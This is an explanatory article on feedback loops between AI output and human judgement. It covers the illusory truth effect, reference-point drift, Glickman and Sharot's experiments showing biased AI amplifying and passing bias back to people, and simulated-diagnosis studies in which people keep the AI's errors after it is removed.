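# Feedback loops between AI output and human judgement

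## What the feedback loop is and how exposure changes judgement

In a human-AI feedback loop, the output of an AI system changes how people judge things, and their changed judgement then shapes what AI systems produce later. People rate a system's answers, label its training data and decide whether it has passed a test. If those people have spent a year reading the system's answers, their judgement may no longer be independent of the system, though developers mostly treat human judgement as a fixed standard.

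Suppose an eye doctor answers patients' written questions about cataract surgery. A large language model (LLM), a program that learns from large amounts of text to write its own, drafts each reply, and the doctor corrects the draft and sends it. Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) studied nine ophthalmologists doing this kind of work on 144 questions in *Editing with AI*. The drafts were generally accurate, and the doctors did much of their editing to adapt generic answers to local practice.

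Suppose the doctor reads such drafts every working day for a year. Each is four paragraphs long and ends with the same list of warning signs. After a while, a two-paragraph reply without the list may look careless to the doctor, even when a colleague wrote it without AI. The hospital then wants a better drafting model, and an obvious way to choose one is to compare the candidates' drafts with what clinicians write. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) evaluates models in a similar way, by how closely their drafts match real clinicians' responses and how much editing they would need. If the hospital uses the doctor's recent replies for the comparison, a model that writes four paragraphs and the list will score well, even though nobody has checked whether patients do better with the longer reply.

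The first step is *exposure*, the repeated reading of AI output. The second is *carry-over*, a change that shows when the doctor judges something without seeing the AI's answer. The third is the *return path*, through which that judgement reaches a later system, for example as ratings, labels, recorded decisions or published text. Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot of University College London ran the first full experiment on the loop, but most of the evidence covers one step at a time and is easily mistaken for evidence of another.

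### Following advice, carrying it over, passing it back

The easiest effect to show is that people follow AI advice on the case at hand, because researchers can compare their answers to the same cases with and without the AI's answer. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators who labelled transcripts by themselves matched an LLM's labels 43.9% of the time on average. When they could see the LLM's suggestions, they matched it 71.5% of the time. This increase shows that the suggestions influenced the experts. The paper also concludes that the suggestions anchored and biased them, but establishing bias requires knowing which labels were correct, since a person can miss a label alone and still recognise it as right once somebody points it out.

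Psychologists call it *automation bias* when people accept a machine's recommendation although other evidence shows it is wrong. Sharma and colleagues saw some of it among the ophthalmologists they studied. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, cite decades of work in which people over-relied on machines in some settings but in others ignored them, or stopped using them after seeing one err. They also warn that a human reviewer under time pressure can end up approving output without really checking it, because the machine has already supplied the framing, the alternatives and the default. Automation bias does not by itself show that people judge worse without the machine, since a doctor who approves a bad draft may still write a good reply alone.

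To test whether the effects of using an AI carry over, researchers can take it away, present new cases, and compare people who had used it with people who never had. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, call this comparison the *skilling effect* and distinguish it from three other effects. To illustrate the differences with invented numbers, suppose doctors who have never used a tool get 70% of cases right. They get 78% right on their first case with the tool, 82% after two hundred cases with it, and 64% when it is taken away after two hundred cases.

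- The *immediate effect*, first use against no use, is 78 − 70 = +8 points.
- The *habituation effect*, long use against first use, is 82 − 78 = +4 points.
- The *global effect*, long use against no use, is 82 − 70 = +12 points, which is always the sum of the immediate and habituation effects.
- The *skilling effect*, removal after long use against no use, is 64 − 70 = −6 points.

A trial that measured only the global effect would appear successful and would not detect the six-point loss. To detect it, Wang and Baiocchi propose a design in which some people always have the tool, some never do, and others gain or lose it at staggered times. The common alternative, randomising each case separately, is unreliable because the "unassisted" cases come from people who may have used the tool minutes earlier. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials, of which only 51 dealt with repeated exposure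 in any way.

Even a clear effect on skill doesn't establish *uptake*, meaning that people have come to share part of the system's own tendency. The doctors who fell to 64% might simply be out of practice, which matters differently for the loop. To show uptake, their unaided errors have to lean the same way as the system's. A doctor who has absorbed a model's habit of missing one sort of complication will miss that sort in particular, rather than making more mistakes of every kind as a doctor out of practice would.

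Human judgement feeds back to AI through data. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 crowdworkers tag excerpts from community conversations with themes such as vaccine hesitancy, some with LLM suggestions and some without. Five people read each excerpt, and a tag counted if three of them chose it. The researchers then used the human tags as the answer key for grading the LLM that had made the suggestions. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed tags and false ones. The same model, GPT-4, scored 0.47 against the key from unassisted workers and 0.79 against the key from workers who had seen its suggestions. One motive for vaccination, "basing decisions on data", appeared 4 times in the unassisted key and 19 times in the assisted one, enough to change what a health department would conclude about its city.

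Here human judgement fed back into the evaluation of an AI system, but no one tested for carry-over. A loop can form without carry-over if people simply follow the AI's suggestions, and that kind is easily fixed by hiding the suggestions while people label. Hiding them does not address carry-over, because annotators still apply the standard that exposure changed. This makes carry-over harder to deal with, and whether it happens depends on how people come to find an answer plausible, complete or correct.

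### Plausible, complete, correct

Repetition makes statements seem truer. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, asked students to rate the truth of 60 plausible statements about politics, sports and the arts on three occasions, two weeks apart. Few students would have known whether the statements were true. Some statements appeared every time and others only once. Ratings rose for the repeated statements, whether true or false, and stayed flat for the rest. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, later showed people statements up to 27 times and found that belief rose with the number of repetitions.

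The usual explanation is *fluency*, the ease with which a person takes something in. A familiar sentence is easier to read, and readers take that ease as a sign of truth. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* describes how a claim also gains belief when its colour contrast makes it easier to read. A rival account, referential theory, holds that repetition strengthens the links between the ideas a statement refers to, so that the statement fits better with what the person already has in memory. An older view, which *Illusory implications* traces to the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, is that people believe any idea when they first meet it and have to work to stop believing it. All three accounts suggest that an adviser who reads polished AI prose all day will tend to believe it more.

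*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants and found a small but dependable effect of 0.37 standard deviations, after correcting for a tendency of small studies to report large effects. Repeating the gist in other words worked about as well as repeating the exact sentence, though few experiments had tested this. This matters for chatbots because they seldom give the same answer twice word for word.

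The effect of repetition on perceived truth averaged 0.47 when people first read the statements passively, but 0.10 when they had to judge each statement's truth immediately. Cues that a statement was false reversed the effect, making repeated statements seem less true than new ones. Delayed feedback was among the strongest of these cues, though that finding comes from only seven measurements. General warnings that some statements might be false made no detectable difference. A doctor who checks every AI draft against the patient's file is therefore probably better protected than one who skims, and a banner saying "AI can make mistakes" probably gives no protection.

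Length affects how complete an answer seems. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people a question with an LLM's answer and explanation and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. In the experiment on length, 179 people saw explanations of three lengths. For GPT-3.5, one of the models, the median long explanation had 115 words and the median short one had 34, while the barest version, about 9 words, stated only the answer and how sure the model was. People's confidence rose with each increase in length, but they did not get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer, readers of the long explanations put more confidence in the right one 54% of the time, compared with 57% for readers of the barest version and 50% expected by chance.

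The experiment used old models, and the readers were mostly not experts in the subjects. Steyvers and colleagues also measured readers' belief that an answer was correct, so the link to completeness is an inference. Readers presumably take a long explanation as a sign that the subject has been covered thoroughly. Each person saw each question only once, so the experiment shows that length affects immediate judgement, but not that reading many long answers makes short ones seem deficient later, as the eye doctor's story requires.

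People often learn what counts as correct from examples. A trainee looks at a shadow on a scan, makes a guess, hears the answer and adjusts. After some hundreds of cases, the trainee has a boundary between "harmless" and "suspicious" that may be hard to put into words. According to one family of theories, exemplar models, the trainee stores the examples and classes each new case with the ones it most resembles. Suppose tissue samples would put the boundary at 6 millimetres, but the answers come from an AI that puts it at 8. The trainee will learn 8, even though the learning process is working normally. The same process would have improved the judgement of a trainee who started at 11. The tissue sample is an *outside check*, evidence about the right answer that depends on neither the AI nor the people it has influenced. Without an outside check, the trainee cannot tell whether the AI's answers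 are making their judgement better or worse.

### The moving reference point

People also judge things by comparison with what they have encountered before. Harry Helson, in *Adaptation-Level Theory* (1964), argued that these past encounters set a neutral point, the *adaptation level*, which behaves like their weighted average. Things above that level seem good, heavy or bright, and things below it seem poor, light or dim. Allen Parducci, in *Category Judgment* (1965), replaced the single average with two quantities. One is the item's position in the range, R = (item − lowest) / (highest − lowest). The other is its rank, F, the share of the other items that fall below it. The judgement is a weighted average of the two, J = wR + (1 − w)F, where w is the weight on range, often near one half.

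Consider an answer whose quality, on some agreed scale, is 60. Two readers meet it after different weeks.

| | Reader with weak answers behind them | Reader with strong answers behind them |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of past answers | 30, 40, 50, 50, 80 | 50, 70, 70, 80, 80 |
| Average of past answers | 50 | 70 |
| The new answer against that average | +10 | −10 |
| Position in range, R | 0.60 | 0.33 |
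| Rank, F | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Judgement, J, with w = ½ | 0.70 | 0.27 |

If both readers set their *acceptance threshold*, the quality an answer must reach before a person accepts it, at J = 0.5, the reader on the left accepts the answer and the one on the right sends it back. The same threshold therefore corresponds to a different actual quality for each reader. In Parducci's version, a single outstanding answer can also affect judgement. Replacing the 80 on the left with 100 lowers R from 0.60 to 0.43, though the rank stays the same.

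How much this affects a return path depends on what people are asked for. Scores out of ten will drift with the reference point, but a choice between two answers side by side should be much more stable, since both are judged against the same history and their order stays the same. The theories also leave open whether the reader on the right sees a worse answer or only uses the word "good" more sparingly, and ratings alone can't distinguish the two. Either way, the drift need not be harmful. Voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site that ranks chatbots by users' votes, became harder to satisfy over time, and higher standards are often desirable in a judge. The drift is a problem when exposure raises people's standards for length or polish but not for accuracy.

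### Neighbouring ideas

The notion that small biases grow as they pass round a circle is older than chatbots. One root is the study of language evolution, where researchers model a chain of learners, each of whom learns from what the previous one said. Write p(h) for a learner's initial leaning towards a hypothesis h, and suppose each learner hears data d, adopts a hypothesis with probability p(h|d), and produces data for the next learner with probability p(d|h). If the hypotheses in one generation follow p(h), then those in the next follow

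$$\sum_d p(h'|d)\sum_h p(d|h)\,p(h)=\sum_d p(h'|d)\,p(d)=p(h').$$

The initial leaning reproduces itself, and under fairly mild conditions the chain converges on that leaning whatever the first learner heard. The original evidence loses its influence because no new evidence enters the chain.

Sun, Nasraoui and Shafto (2020), in *Evolution and impact of bias in human and machine learning algorithm interaction*, applied this framework to recommender systems, the programs that pick films, products or news for users. In these systems, the last output also determines what the person sees next, and the person's response becomes training data. They call the result *iterated algorithmic bias*. In one of their simulations, a filter that showed only items it predicted to be relevant ended up at risk of hiding 4% of the relevant items. In a similar simulation with real-life ratings, the figure was 75%.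 Remedies are hard to judge from a single round of feedback. Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025), in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, screened 347 papers and found 24 that tested a remedy through repeated rounds of retraining or with live users.

In recommender research, *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) sorts loops by the part of the process that a decision feeds back into. The decision may change who comes to be judged (a *sampling loop*), what the system measures about them (a *feature loop*) or what later happens to them (an *outcome loop*). An *individual loop* changes the person, as when a news feed shifts a reader's opinions. An *ML model loop* changes the training data, as when a hiring program gets data only on the candidates it helped to hire. The eye doctor's case combines these last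 two. Loops can also correct errors. In one of the paper's simulations, the system had underestimated one group's interests, and feedback from actual clicks corrected the estimate.

An individual loop can run even when the AI doesn't change. In an experiment from *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), 201 people chose over five rounds between taking one box and taking two, and learned each time what an AI had predicted. When the AI always predicted two boxes, more and more people took two, so its accuracy rose although it had learned nothing. Anyone who looked only at its accuracy would have concluded that the AI had improved.

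In *Human-AI coevolution*, Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025) use the title phrase for any process in which people and AI algorithms continuously influence each other. The term is broad enough to include navigation apps that send drivers down the same side street, which changes traffic and future route suggestions without changing anyone's idea of a good route. Pedreschi and colleagues also explain that field evidence is thin because researchers would need to know what the system recommended in each round, how people reacted and when the company retrained the system on their reactions, and platforms rarely publish these records.

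*Model collapse* is a separate problem, though people often mention it alongside this one. When each new model trains on text written by earlier models, rare words and unusual cases gradually drop out. This can happen without anyone changing or even reading the text. Pedreschi and colleagues distinguish it from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model to produce answers that people rate highly, so human judgement is part of the loop. The remedies also differ. To counter model collapse, developers can keep text from before chatbots, filter out machine-written material or pay people to write new text. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno place their own concern "one step upstream, in people", where even newly commissioned human text may already contain patterns from the model output its author reads every day.

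## The University College London experiments: a small bias passed from people to AI and back

Platforms rarely publish the records that researchers would need to follow a whole feedback loop. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) instead trained a small AI on one group's answers and showed its output to another group. They recruited 1,401 people online across all their experiments. In the central task, participants judged whether a set of faces was, on average, more happy or more sad.

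### From people to the network

Each participant saw an array of 12 faces for half a second. The faces came from a series of 50 images that blend a sad photo into a happy one, so every face had a rank from 1 (fully sad) to 50 (fully happy). The average rank determined whether the right answer was "more sad" or "more happy". The researchers also made a mirror version of each array, in which a face of rank 21, for example, became one of rank 30, so exactly half of the arrays were more sad. A person with no bias would therefore answer "more sad" about half the time, however many mistakes they made.

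The first 50 participants judged 100 arrays each and answered "more sad" 53.08% of the time (95% confidence interval 51% to 56%). Most of this small bias came from the first quarter of the session, when they answered "more sad" 56.72% of the time. The figure fell to 51.87% afterwards, so people mostly corrected themselves with practice.

Glickman and Sharot then used all 5,000 answers, including the early mistakes, to train a convolutional neural network, a common type of program for classifying images. It classified 65.33% of 300 new arrays as more sad, when the true share was again half. This is *amplification*, a stronger bias in the system than in the human data it learned from. When the researchers trained the network on the correct answers instead, it got 96% right, so it was capable of doing the task well.

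The participants' answers were right 63% of the time, and the network they trained was right 66% of the time. Combining these figures with the size of each lean shows that people called about 66% of the sad arrays sad, and about 40% of the happy ones. The network called about 81% of the sad arrays sad, and about 49% of the happy ones. It was therefore slightly more accurate than the participants but much more likely to answer "sad", so a developer who checked only its accuracy would have seen an improvement.

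### Why a small lean became a large one

Glickman and Sharot suspected that the cause was noise (inconsistency in the human answers). To test this, they trained the network on other sets of labels and compared the results. In the table, "lean" is the number of percentage points by which "more sad" exceeds 50%.

| Training labels | Labels that were right | Lean in the labels | Network answers that were right | Lean in the network's answers |
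|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 100% | 0 | 96% | 1 |
| Correct answers, with 3% switched | 97% | 3 | 94% | 3 |
| Participants' answers | 63% | 3 | 66% | 15 |
| Random answers with a slight lean | 50% | 3 | 50% | 50 |

The same 3-point bias stayed at 3 points when the labels were otherwise accurate, but grew to 50 points, the largest possible, when they were otherwise random.

The random case is the easiest to work through. The labels have no connection with the faces, but 53% of them are "more sad". Suppose the network answers "more sad" for a share *q* of the arrays. Its answers will then match the labels at a rate of

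$$0.53q + 0.47(1-q) = 0.47 + 0.06q.$$

The match rate is highest when *q* is 1. Answering "more sad" every time matches 53% of the labels, whereas setting *q* to 0.53, the proportion in the labels, matches only 50.2%. Training rewards the network for matching labels, so it learns to give the same answer every time. With nearly clean labels, this strategy would still match only 53%, far below the 92% that a network using the faces matched.

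Real human answers lie between these extremes. In an example with invented numbers, people judge 100 arrays. They answer "more sad" 70% of the time for the 40 that look clearly sad, 36% for the 40 that look clearly happy, and 53% for the 20 that are hard to tell, which gives 28 + 14.4 + 10.6 = 53 "more sad" answers. A network that gives each kind of array its more common label will answer "more sad" 60 times, for the 40 clearly sad arrays and all 20 hard ones. The bias toward "more sad" grows from 3 points to 10, entirely because of the hard arrays. The actual network showed a larger bias, presumably because it could not sort the arrays so neatly and more of them were hard for it to classify.

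The bias grows when the network turns a nearly even split in people's judgements into a single answer. If it had learned the right proportions and reported "53% likely to be sad", or picked its answers at random in that proportion, it would have passed on the original bias without increasing it.

Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, derived a general version of this result. They considered two classes whose measurements form overlapping bell curves. Let *p* be the share of the more common class and *D* the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. The most accurate classifier possible will predict the common class for a share of cases equal to

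$$1-(1-p)\,\Phi\!\left(\beta+\tfrac{D}{2}\right)-p\,\Phi\!\left(\beta-\tfrac{D}{2}\right),\qquad \beta=-\frac{1}{D}\ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where Φ(*z*) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. Putting in *p* = 0.53 gives 53% when the classes are well apart (*D* = 3), 55% at *D* = 1, 69% at *D* = 0.25 and 89% at *D* = 0.1. As the evidence in each case gets weaker, knowing which label is more common becomes more useful than looking at the case.

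Leino and colleagues showed that nobody can remove this kind of amplification without making the classifier less accurate, where accuracy means agreement with the labels. When the labels are people's mistaken answers, removing the amplification makes the classifier agree less with those mistakes, which may do no harm.

Leino and colleagues also found an avoidable kind of bias amplification. Gradient descent, the usual training method, gives too much weight to weak clues when there is too little data. If more of those clues point towards one class, the predictions favour that class even when both classes are equally common. By removing such clues from a classifier that labelled faces "attractive", they eliminated 95% of its bias. The faces experiment doesn't show how much of the network's 15-point lean was avoidable in this way. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and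 colleagues (2025) describe the foundations of bias amplification as poorly understood, although they also show ways in which standard training can favour a majority group.

The table suggests that disagreement among the people who supply labels matters as much to the wider feedback loop as their bias. If specialists split 53 to 47 on borderline scans, a system trained to give one verdict per scan could give the majority's verdict on almost all of them. It would have much less room to exaggerate the specialists' slight preference if its labels came from tissue samples.

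### From the network back to people

Fifty new participants first judged 150 arrays alone. They too leaned slightly toward "more sad" at first, giving that answer 52.23% of the time in the first block, but the lean disappeared, and their average over the whole baseline was 49.9%. They then judged 300 more arrays alongside the network, which the researchers described as an AI algorithm trained to perform the task. On each trial, participants answered, saw the AI's answer for two seconds, and could then change their own.

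In a secondary finding, participants changed their answers 32.72% of the time when the AI disagreed with them. In a separate experiment, people who had no partner but got a chance to reconsider changed their answers on 3.97% of trials.

Glickman and Sharot were more interested in the first answer on each trial, which participants could not have copied from the AI because they gave it before seeing the AI's judgement of that array. Even so, the share of "more sad" first answers rose from 50.72% in the first block with the AI to 61.44% in the last, averaging 56.3%. By the last block, participants had moved about three quarters of the way from their baseline to the network's 65.33%. This shift is carry-over, and it is also uptake because their answers moved in the same direction as the AI's.

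These people had no bias left by the end of the baseline, so it is slightly misleading to say that the AI amplified it. The first group's bias had also appeared mostly early in their session. The network learned from all of that group's answers, including the early ones, and its output brought the bias back in people who had already lost it.

Participants knew that the AI's answer was coming, so some may also have learned to answer "more sad" on doubtful arrays because they disliked being contradicted, without seeing the arrays as any sadder. Glickman and Sharot fitted computational models to the data and concluded that people had learned the bias, rather than just adopting the AI's judgements. A more direct test would be to remove the AI and measure how much of the bias remained.

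### The AI's signal and its reputation

The researchers also tested whether the same thing would happen with people in the network's place. They showed 50 participants the arrays together with the first group's answers, then had each participant judge ten new arrays. These participants answered "more sad" 54.8% of the time, not reliably different from the first group's 53.08%. Another 50 participants then did the task with these human answers as their partner's. The share of "more sad" among their own first answers changed little, from 50.6% to 51.45%, and showed no upward trend.

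An AI partner differs from a human one in the answers it gives and in what people believe about it. Glickman and Sharot separated these two differences by swapping the labels. One new group of 50 people saw the network's answers but believed they came from another participant. Another 50 saw human answers but believed they came from an AI.

| Source of the answers | What participants believed | Rise in "more sad" first answers over baseline | First block to last block | Switched when contradicted |
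|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 6.4 points | 50.7% to 61.4% | 32.7% |
| AI | A person | 3.9 points | 50.5% to 55.3% | 16.8% |
| People | AI | 2.5 points | 49.0% to 54.6% | 31.8% |
| People | A person | 0.9 points | No reliable change | 11.3% |

Whether people changed their answers when contradicted depended mostly on who they thought had contradicted them. They switched about a third of the time when they thought it was an AI, even if the answers were really human, and much less often when they thought it was a person. Their own first answers depended more on what the answers they received actually were. Averaged across the table, receiving the network's answers added about 3.5 points to the drift, and believing the answers came from an AI added about 2. The evidence that this belief affected first answers was also statistically weaker, with a steeper rise over the blocks but no reliable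 difference in the overall average. Telling people that an adviser is human would therefore have weakened the drift in this experiment, but wouldn't have stopped it.

The companion article *AI-induced hyper-learning in humans* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) explains why people might learn faster from an AI than from one another. One reason is that an AI's answers have a high signal-to-noise ratio. A pattern is easier to pick up from a partner that calls every ambiguous array of faces sad than from one whose answers vary. The article also mentions people's belief that AI knows more and AI's ability to produce persuasive arguments, though the network in the faces task gave no arguments.

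The human control has a weakness. The "other participant" was a composite of 50 people, with six answers from each, so it mixed 50 sets of habits. Its lean was only about 5 points, against the network's 15. A single person with a strong and steady lean might have taught participants as much as the AI did. People can amplify bias among themselves. In *Resampling reduces bias amplification in experimental social networks*, Hardy, Thompson and colleagues found that participants made more biased decisions when they belonged to a social network. The bias in that task came from motivation rather than perception.

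The AI label doesn't affect people in every study. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, participants had to tell real faces from synthetic ones, with guidance they believed came from either a person or an AI. They were equally accurate in both cases and followed the guidance to a similar degree. The label's effect probably depends on the task and on what people expect machines to be good at.

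### Moving dots: consistent errors and random ones

The network in the faces task was biased and also wrong a third of the time. To control these properties separately, Glickman and Sharot wrote three simple algorithms for another experiment. Its 120 participants watched 100 moving dots for one second and estimated what percentage had moved from left to right. The accurate algorithm always gave the correct percentage. The biased one gave percentages that were too high, by 25 points on average. The noisy one was also wrong by about 25 points on average, but in both directions.

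After 30 trials alone, participants did 30 with each algorithm, in varying order. On each trial, they again committed themselves before seeing the algorithm's figure, by giving an estimate and deciding how much weight the algorithm should get in a joint answer. For example, a participant who estimated 53% and gave the algorithm 60% of the weight would end up with a joint answer of 65% if the algorithm's figure was 73%.

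Working alone, participants overestimated rightward movement by 0.62 points on average. With the biased algorithm, this grew to 2.66 points. The noisy algorithm, whose errors were just as large, produced no reliable bias, so people were picking up the consistent direction of the biased algorithm's errors. The accurate algorithm reduced the average size of people's own errors from 15.03 points to 13.48. In follow-up experiments, 50 people worked only with the biased algorithm for five blocks, and their bias grew to about 5 points on average. Another 50 did the same with the accurate algorithm, and their average error fell by 3.55 points. Both effects increased from block to block.

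Given these results, the drift is hard to explain as simple gullibility. People usually improve when they learn from a source that seems better than they are, and Glickman and Sharot point out that such learning can be rational. The accurate algorithm in effect gave participants the right answers. Participants were not told which algorithm was accurate, and their only evidence was a one-second look at the dots.

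People adopted a much smaller part of the bias here than in the faces task, about 2 points out of 25 in the main experiment. One possible reason is the form of the answer. A slight shift in perception moves an estimate on a scale from 0 to 100 only slightly, but it can change the answer in many borderline cases when people choose between two words. If that is right, a biased adviser would affect yes-or-no decisions, such as "refer" or "don't refer", more strongly than numerical estimates.

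People's errors were about the same size overall with the biased algorithm (14.73 points) as when they worked alone (15.03 points). As with the network, measuring only accuracy would not have revealed a problem.

Participants were also largely unaware of how much the biased algorithm had influenced them. Afterwards, they rated each algorithm's influence on them from 1 to 7, and rated the accurate one clearly higher than the biased one. Glickman and Sharot calculated that the two had influenced people equally. "Equally" is a little strong, because the calculation puts a gain in accuracy and a gain in bias on one scale and relies on finding no significant difference. But participants also didn't rate the biased algorithm significantly higher than the noisy one, although only the biased one had made their judgements more biased. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about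 important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports a similar lack of awareness among people whose attitudes shifted after they wrote with biased suggestions. Asking annotators whether an AI has influenced them is therefore a poor way to protect a set of labels from bias.

### Portraits of financial managers

The last of the main experiments used a real product, Stable Diffusion, which generates images from written descriptions. When the researchers asked it for headshots of a financial manager, 85% of the images showed White men. In the United States, men of all races make up 44.3% of financial managers.

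One hundred participants looked at six faces at a time, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups (White, Asian and Black), and picked the person they thought most likely to be a financial manager, repeating this 100 times. Half of them then viewed 100 sets of three AI-generated portraits, for 1.5 seconds a set, while the other half saw fractal patterns. Everyone then repeated the original task. Those who had seen the portraits chose White men 38.20% of the time, up from 32.36%. In the fractal group, the rate went from 28.42% to 27.28%. Random picking would have given about 17%, so both groups favoured White men from the start.

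This is a cleaner test of carry-over than the faces task, because no AI output was on the screen or about to appear when people made their second set of choices. The cause of the change is less clear. The researchers had told participants that the portraits were AI images of financial managers, and some may have guessed the purpose. The comparison with fractals rules out the effect of repeating the task, but portraits showing a realistic mix of people would have been a better comparison because they would have isolated the effect of the skew. Photos from a magazine's archive with the same skew might have had the same effect as the AI images.

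Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025), in *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, ran a related test on 782 people. Participants chose character traits for strangers from their faces, first alone and then with what they believed was an AI's help. Advice that matched gender stereotypes made their choices more stereotyped. Advice that went against the stereotypes eliminated the bias and in effect reversed it, although this influence spread less well. Because participants could see the advice while choosing, the experiment measured how much they followed it, not whether it affected later choices made without it. The reversal is still consistent with the result from the accurate dots algorithm, because in both cases the direction of the influence depended on what the AI supplied.

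### How far one pass goes

In the faces experiment, researchers trained a network on human answers, and the network then changed other people's answers. They didn't train a second network on those changed answers. The algorithms in the dots experiment weren't trained on human answers, and Stable Diffusion wasn't trained on responses from the people who saw its portraits. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) describes a loop in which biases compound, making each generation of models more distorted than the last. The University College London results make this plausible but don't demonstrate it. A second network might be more biased than the first, or the bias might level off. Any estimate of how fast the bias grows would need to account for how noisy the new labels were and whether correct ones were mixed in.

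Some later work on networks that include both people and AI had more benign results. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment on the repeated revision of stories, in which AI-only groups lost diversity while mixed groups kept a better balance between diversity and creativity. It also cites preliminary evidence that opinions ended up less polarised in mixed networks. Diversity and polarisation are different from the bias that Glickman and Sharot measured, but these findings suggest that feedback loops between people and AI do not always have an amplifying effect.

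Outside the laboratory it is also difficult to tell who influenced whom. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of LLMs with those of human forecasters and found that the two patterns already correlated at 0.87 before ChatGPT existed. The models had probably inherited their biases from human writing, but anyone who looked only at recent forecasts could have concluded that people were absorbing biases from the models. The paper suggests that the danger is that models confirm biases people already have, so a forecaster who consults a model with the same bias may lose a chance to correct it. The baseline blocks in the London experiments avoid this confusion about the direction of influence, which is a large part of why the evidence is good.

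No independent team appears to have published a direct replication. Glickman and Sharot repeated several of the effects, including the amplification with a different network design and the portrait result with a slightly changed task, and they made their data public. In *Why I don't trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, Collins (2025) complains that fewer than a tenth of the papers Collins has read in this field make their data public, and advises readers to change their minds only slightly until independent, preregistered replications agree. Collins doesn't discuss this paper, but some of the advice applies to it. Most groups had 50 people, and the evidence is modest for the participants' original bias (*p* = 0.017) and for the difference between the portrait and fractal groups (*p* = 0.02). The evidence for the drift towards the network in the faces task is much stronger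 (*p* < 0.001).

Participants who saw 12 faces for half a second also had very little information to weigh against the AI's answer. An eye doctor has the patient's file, training, colleagues and, some weeks later, the patient's recovery. Any of these could slow the drift toward the AI's bias, though a doctor also uses the system for far longer than these participants, who completed 300 trials, and that could strengthen the drift.

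Glickman and Sharot suggested that making people aware of AI bias might protect them from acquiring it, and *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* has since reported that warnings reduce the bias people acquire. Glickman and Sharot also left open how long the acquired bias lasts. Experiments with a simulated medical task address the narrower question of whether people keep making the AI's errors immediately after researchers remove the AI.

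## Simulated diagnosis: errors that remain after the AI is removed

In the faces task, participants always knew the network's answer was about to appear, and some may have been anticipating it. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, ruled this out by removing the AI partway through and having people continue without it.

Participants checked tissue samples for an invented disease called Lindsay Syndrome. Each sample was a square of 2,500 cells, some dark pink and some light yellow. Half of the participants learned from the instructions that a sample with more dark cells was positive and one with more light cells was negative. The other half learned the opposite rule, and the AI's labels were reversed to match. Everyone had to get at least five of six practice samples right to stay in the study.

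The "AI" was a fixed set of labels, one above each sample. In the main version, 50 of the 60 labels were correct. The other ten samples had 40% dark cells and 60% light ones, so they were negative, but the AI labelled them all positive. The researchers kept these samples out of the opening trials so that participants had time to start trusting the AI.

People did the task well without help, misclassifying about 6% of the 40/60 samples and almost none of the others. In the first experiment, 84 psychology students working alone misclassified an average of 0.7 of the ten critical samples, while 85 students with the AI misclassified 2.2, a difference of 0.59 standard deviations. This difference shows only that people followed bad advice on the case they were judging.

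### Judging alone afterwards

Two further experiments, with adults recruited online, tested whether errors persisted after the AI was removed. In the first, 100 people classified 60 samples with the AI and 99 classified them without it, then both groups classified 25 new samples alone. In the second, 197 people classified 40 samples with the AI and 40 without it; one group used the AI first and the other used it second. In *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025) repeated the first of these experiments with 86 medical students. The table shows the share of 40/60 samples each group misclassified.

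| Participants | Order | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online adults, 60 then 25 samples | With the AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
| | Alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| Online adults, 40 then 40 samples | With the AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| | Alone, then with the AI | 7% | 37% |
| Medical students, 60 then 25 samples | With the AI, then alone | 35% | 26% |
| | Alone throughout | 1% | 1% |

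Measured against people who had never used the AI, carry-over is 13 points in the first pair of rows (18% against 5%) and 25 points among the medical students. In the middle pair it is 26 points, because the fair comparison for the 33% is the other group's 7% in its first phase, before it had seen the AI. The AI in that experiment was wrong on a quarter of its samples instead of a sixth, which may be why so little of the error went away.

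Practising alone first did not protect people, although Vicente and Matute had hoped it would. In the group that began alone, the error rate rose from 7% to 37% once the AI was on.

The researchers considered two explanations for the errors that remained. Participants might have stopped looking closely while the AI was on and been slow to start again, or they might have learned a new rule from its labels. Careless participants should also have misclassified the mirror-image samples, which had 60% dark cells and 40% light ones, but after the AI was removed, people got only 1% to 2% of these wrong. It seems more likely that some participants had moved the boundary between negative and positive, so that they counted a sample with 40% dark cells as positive.

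If the boundary had moved, it should also have changed how people classified samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the AI had never labelled and the rule did not cover. People who had used the AI put 58% of these samples in the category the AI had wrongly given to the 40/60 samples, compared with 43% for people who had not. The figures were 74% and 53% in the experiment with two orders, and 76% and 39% among the medical students.

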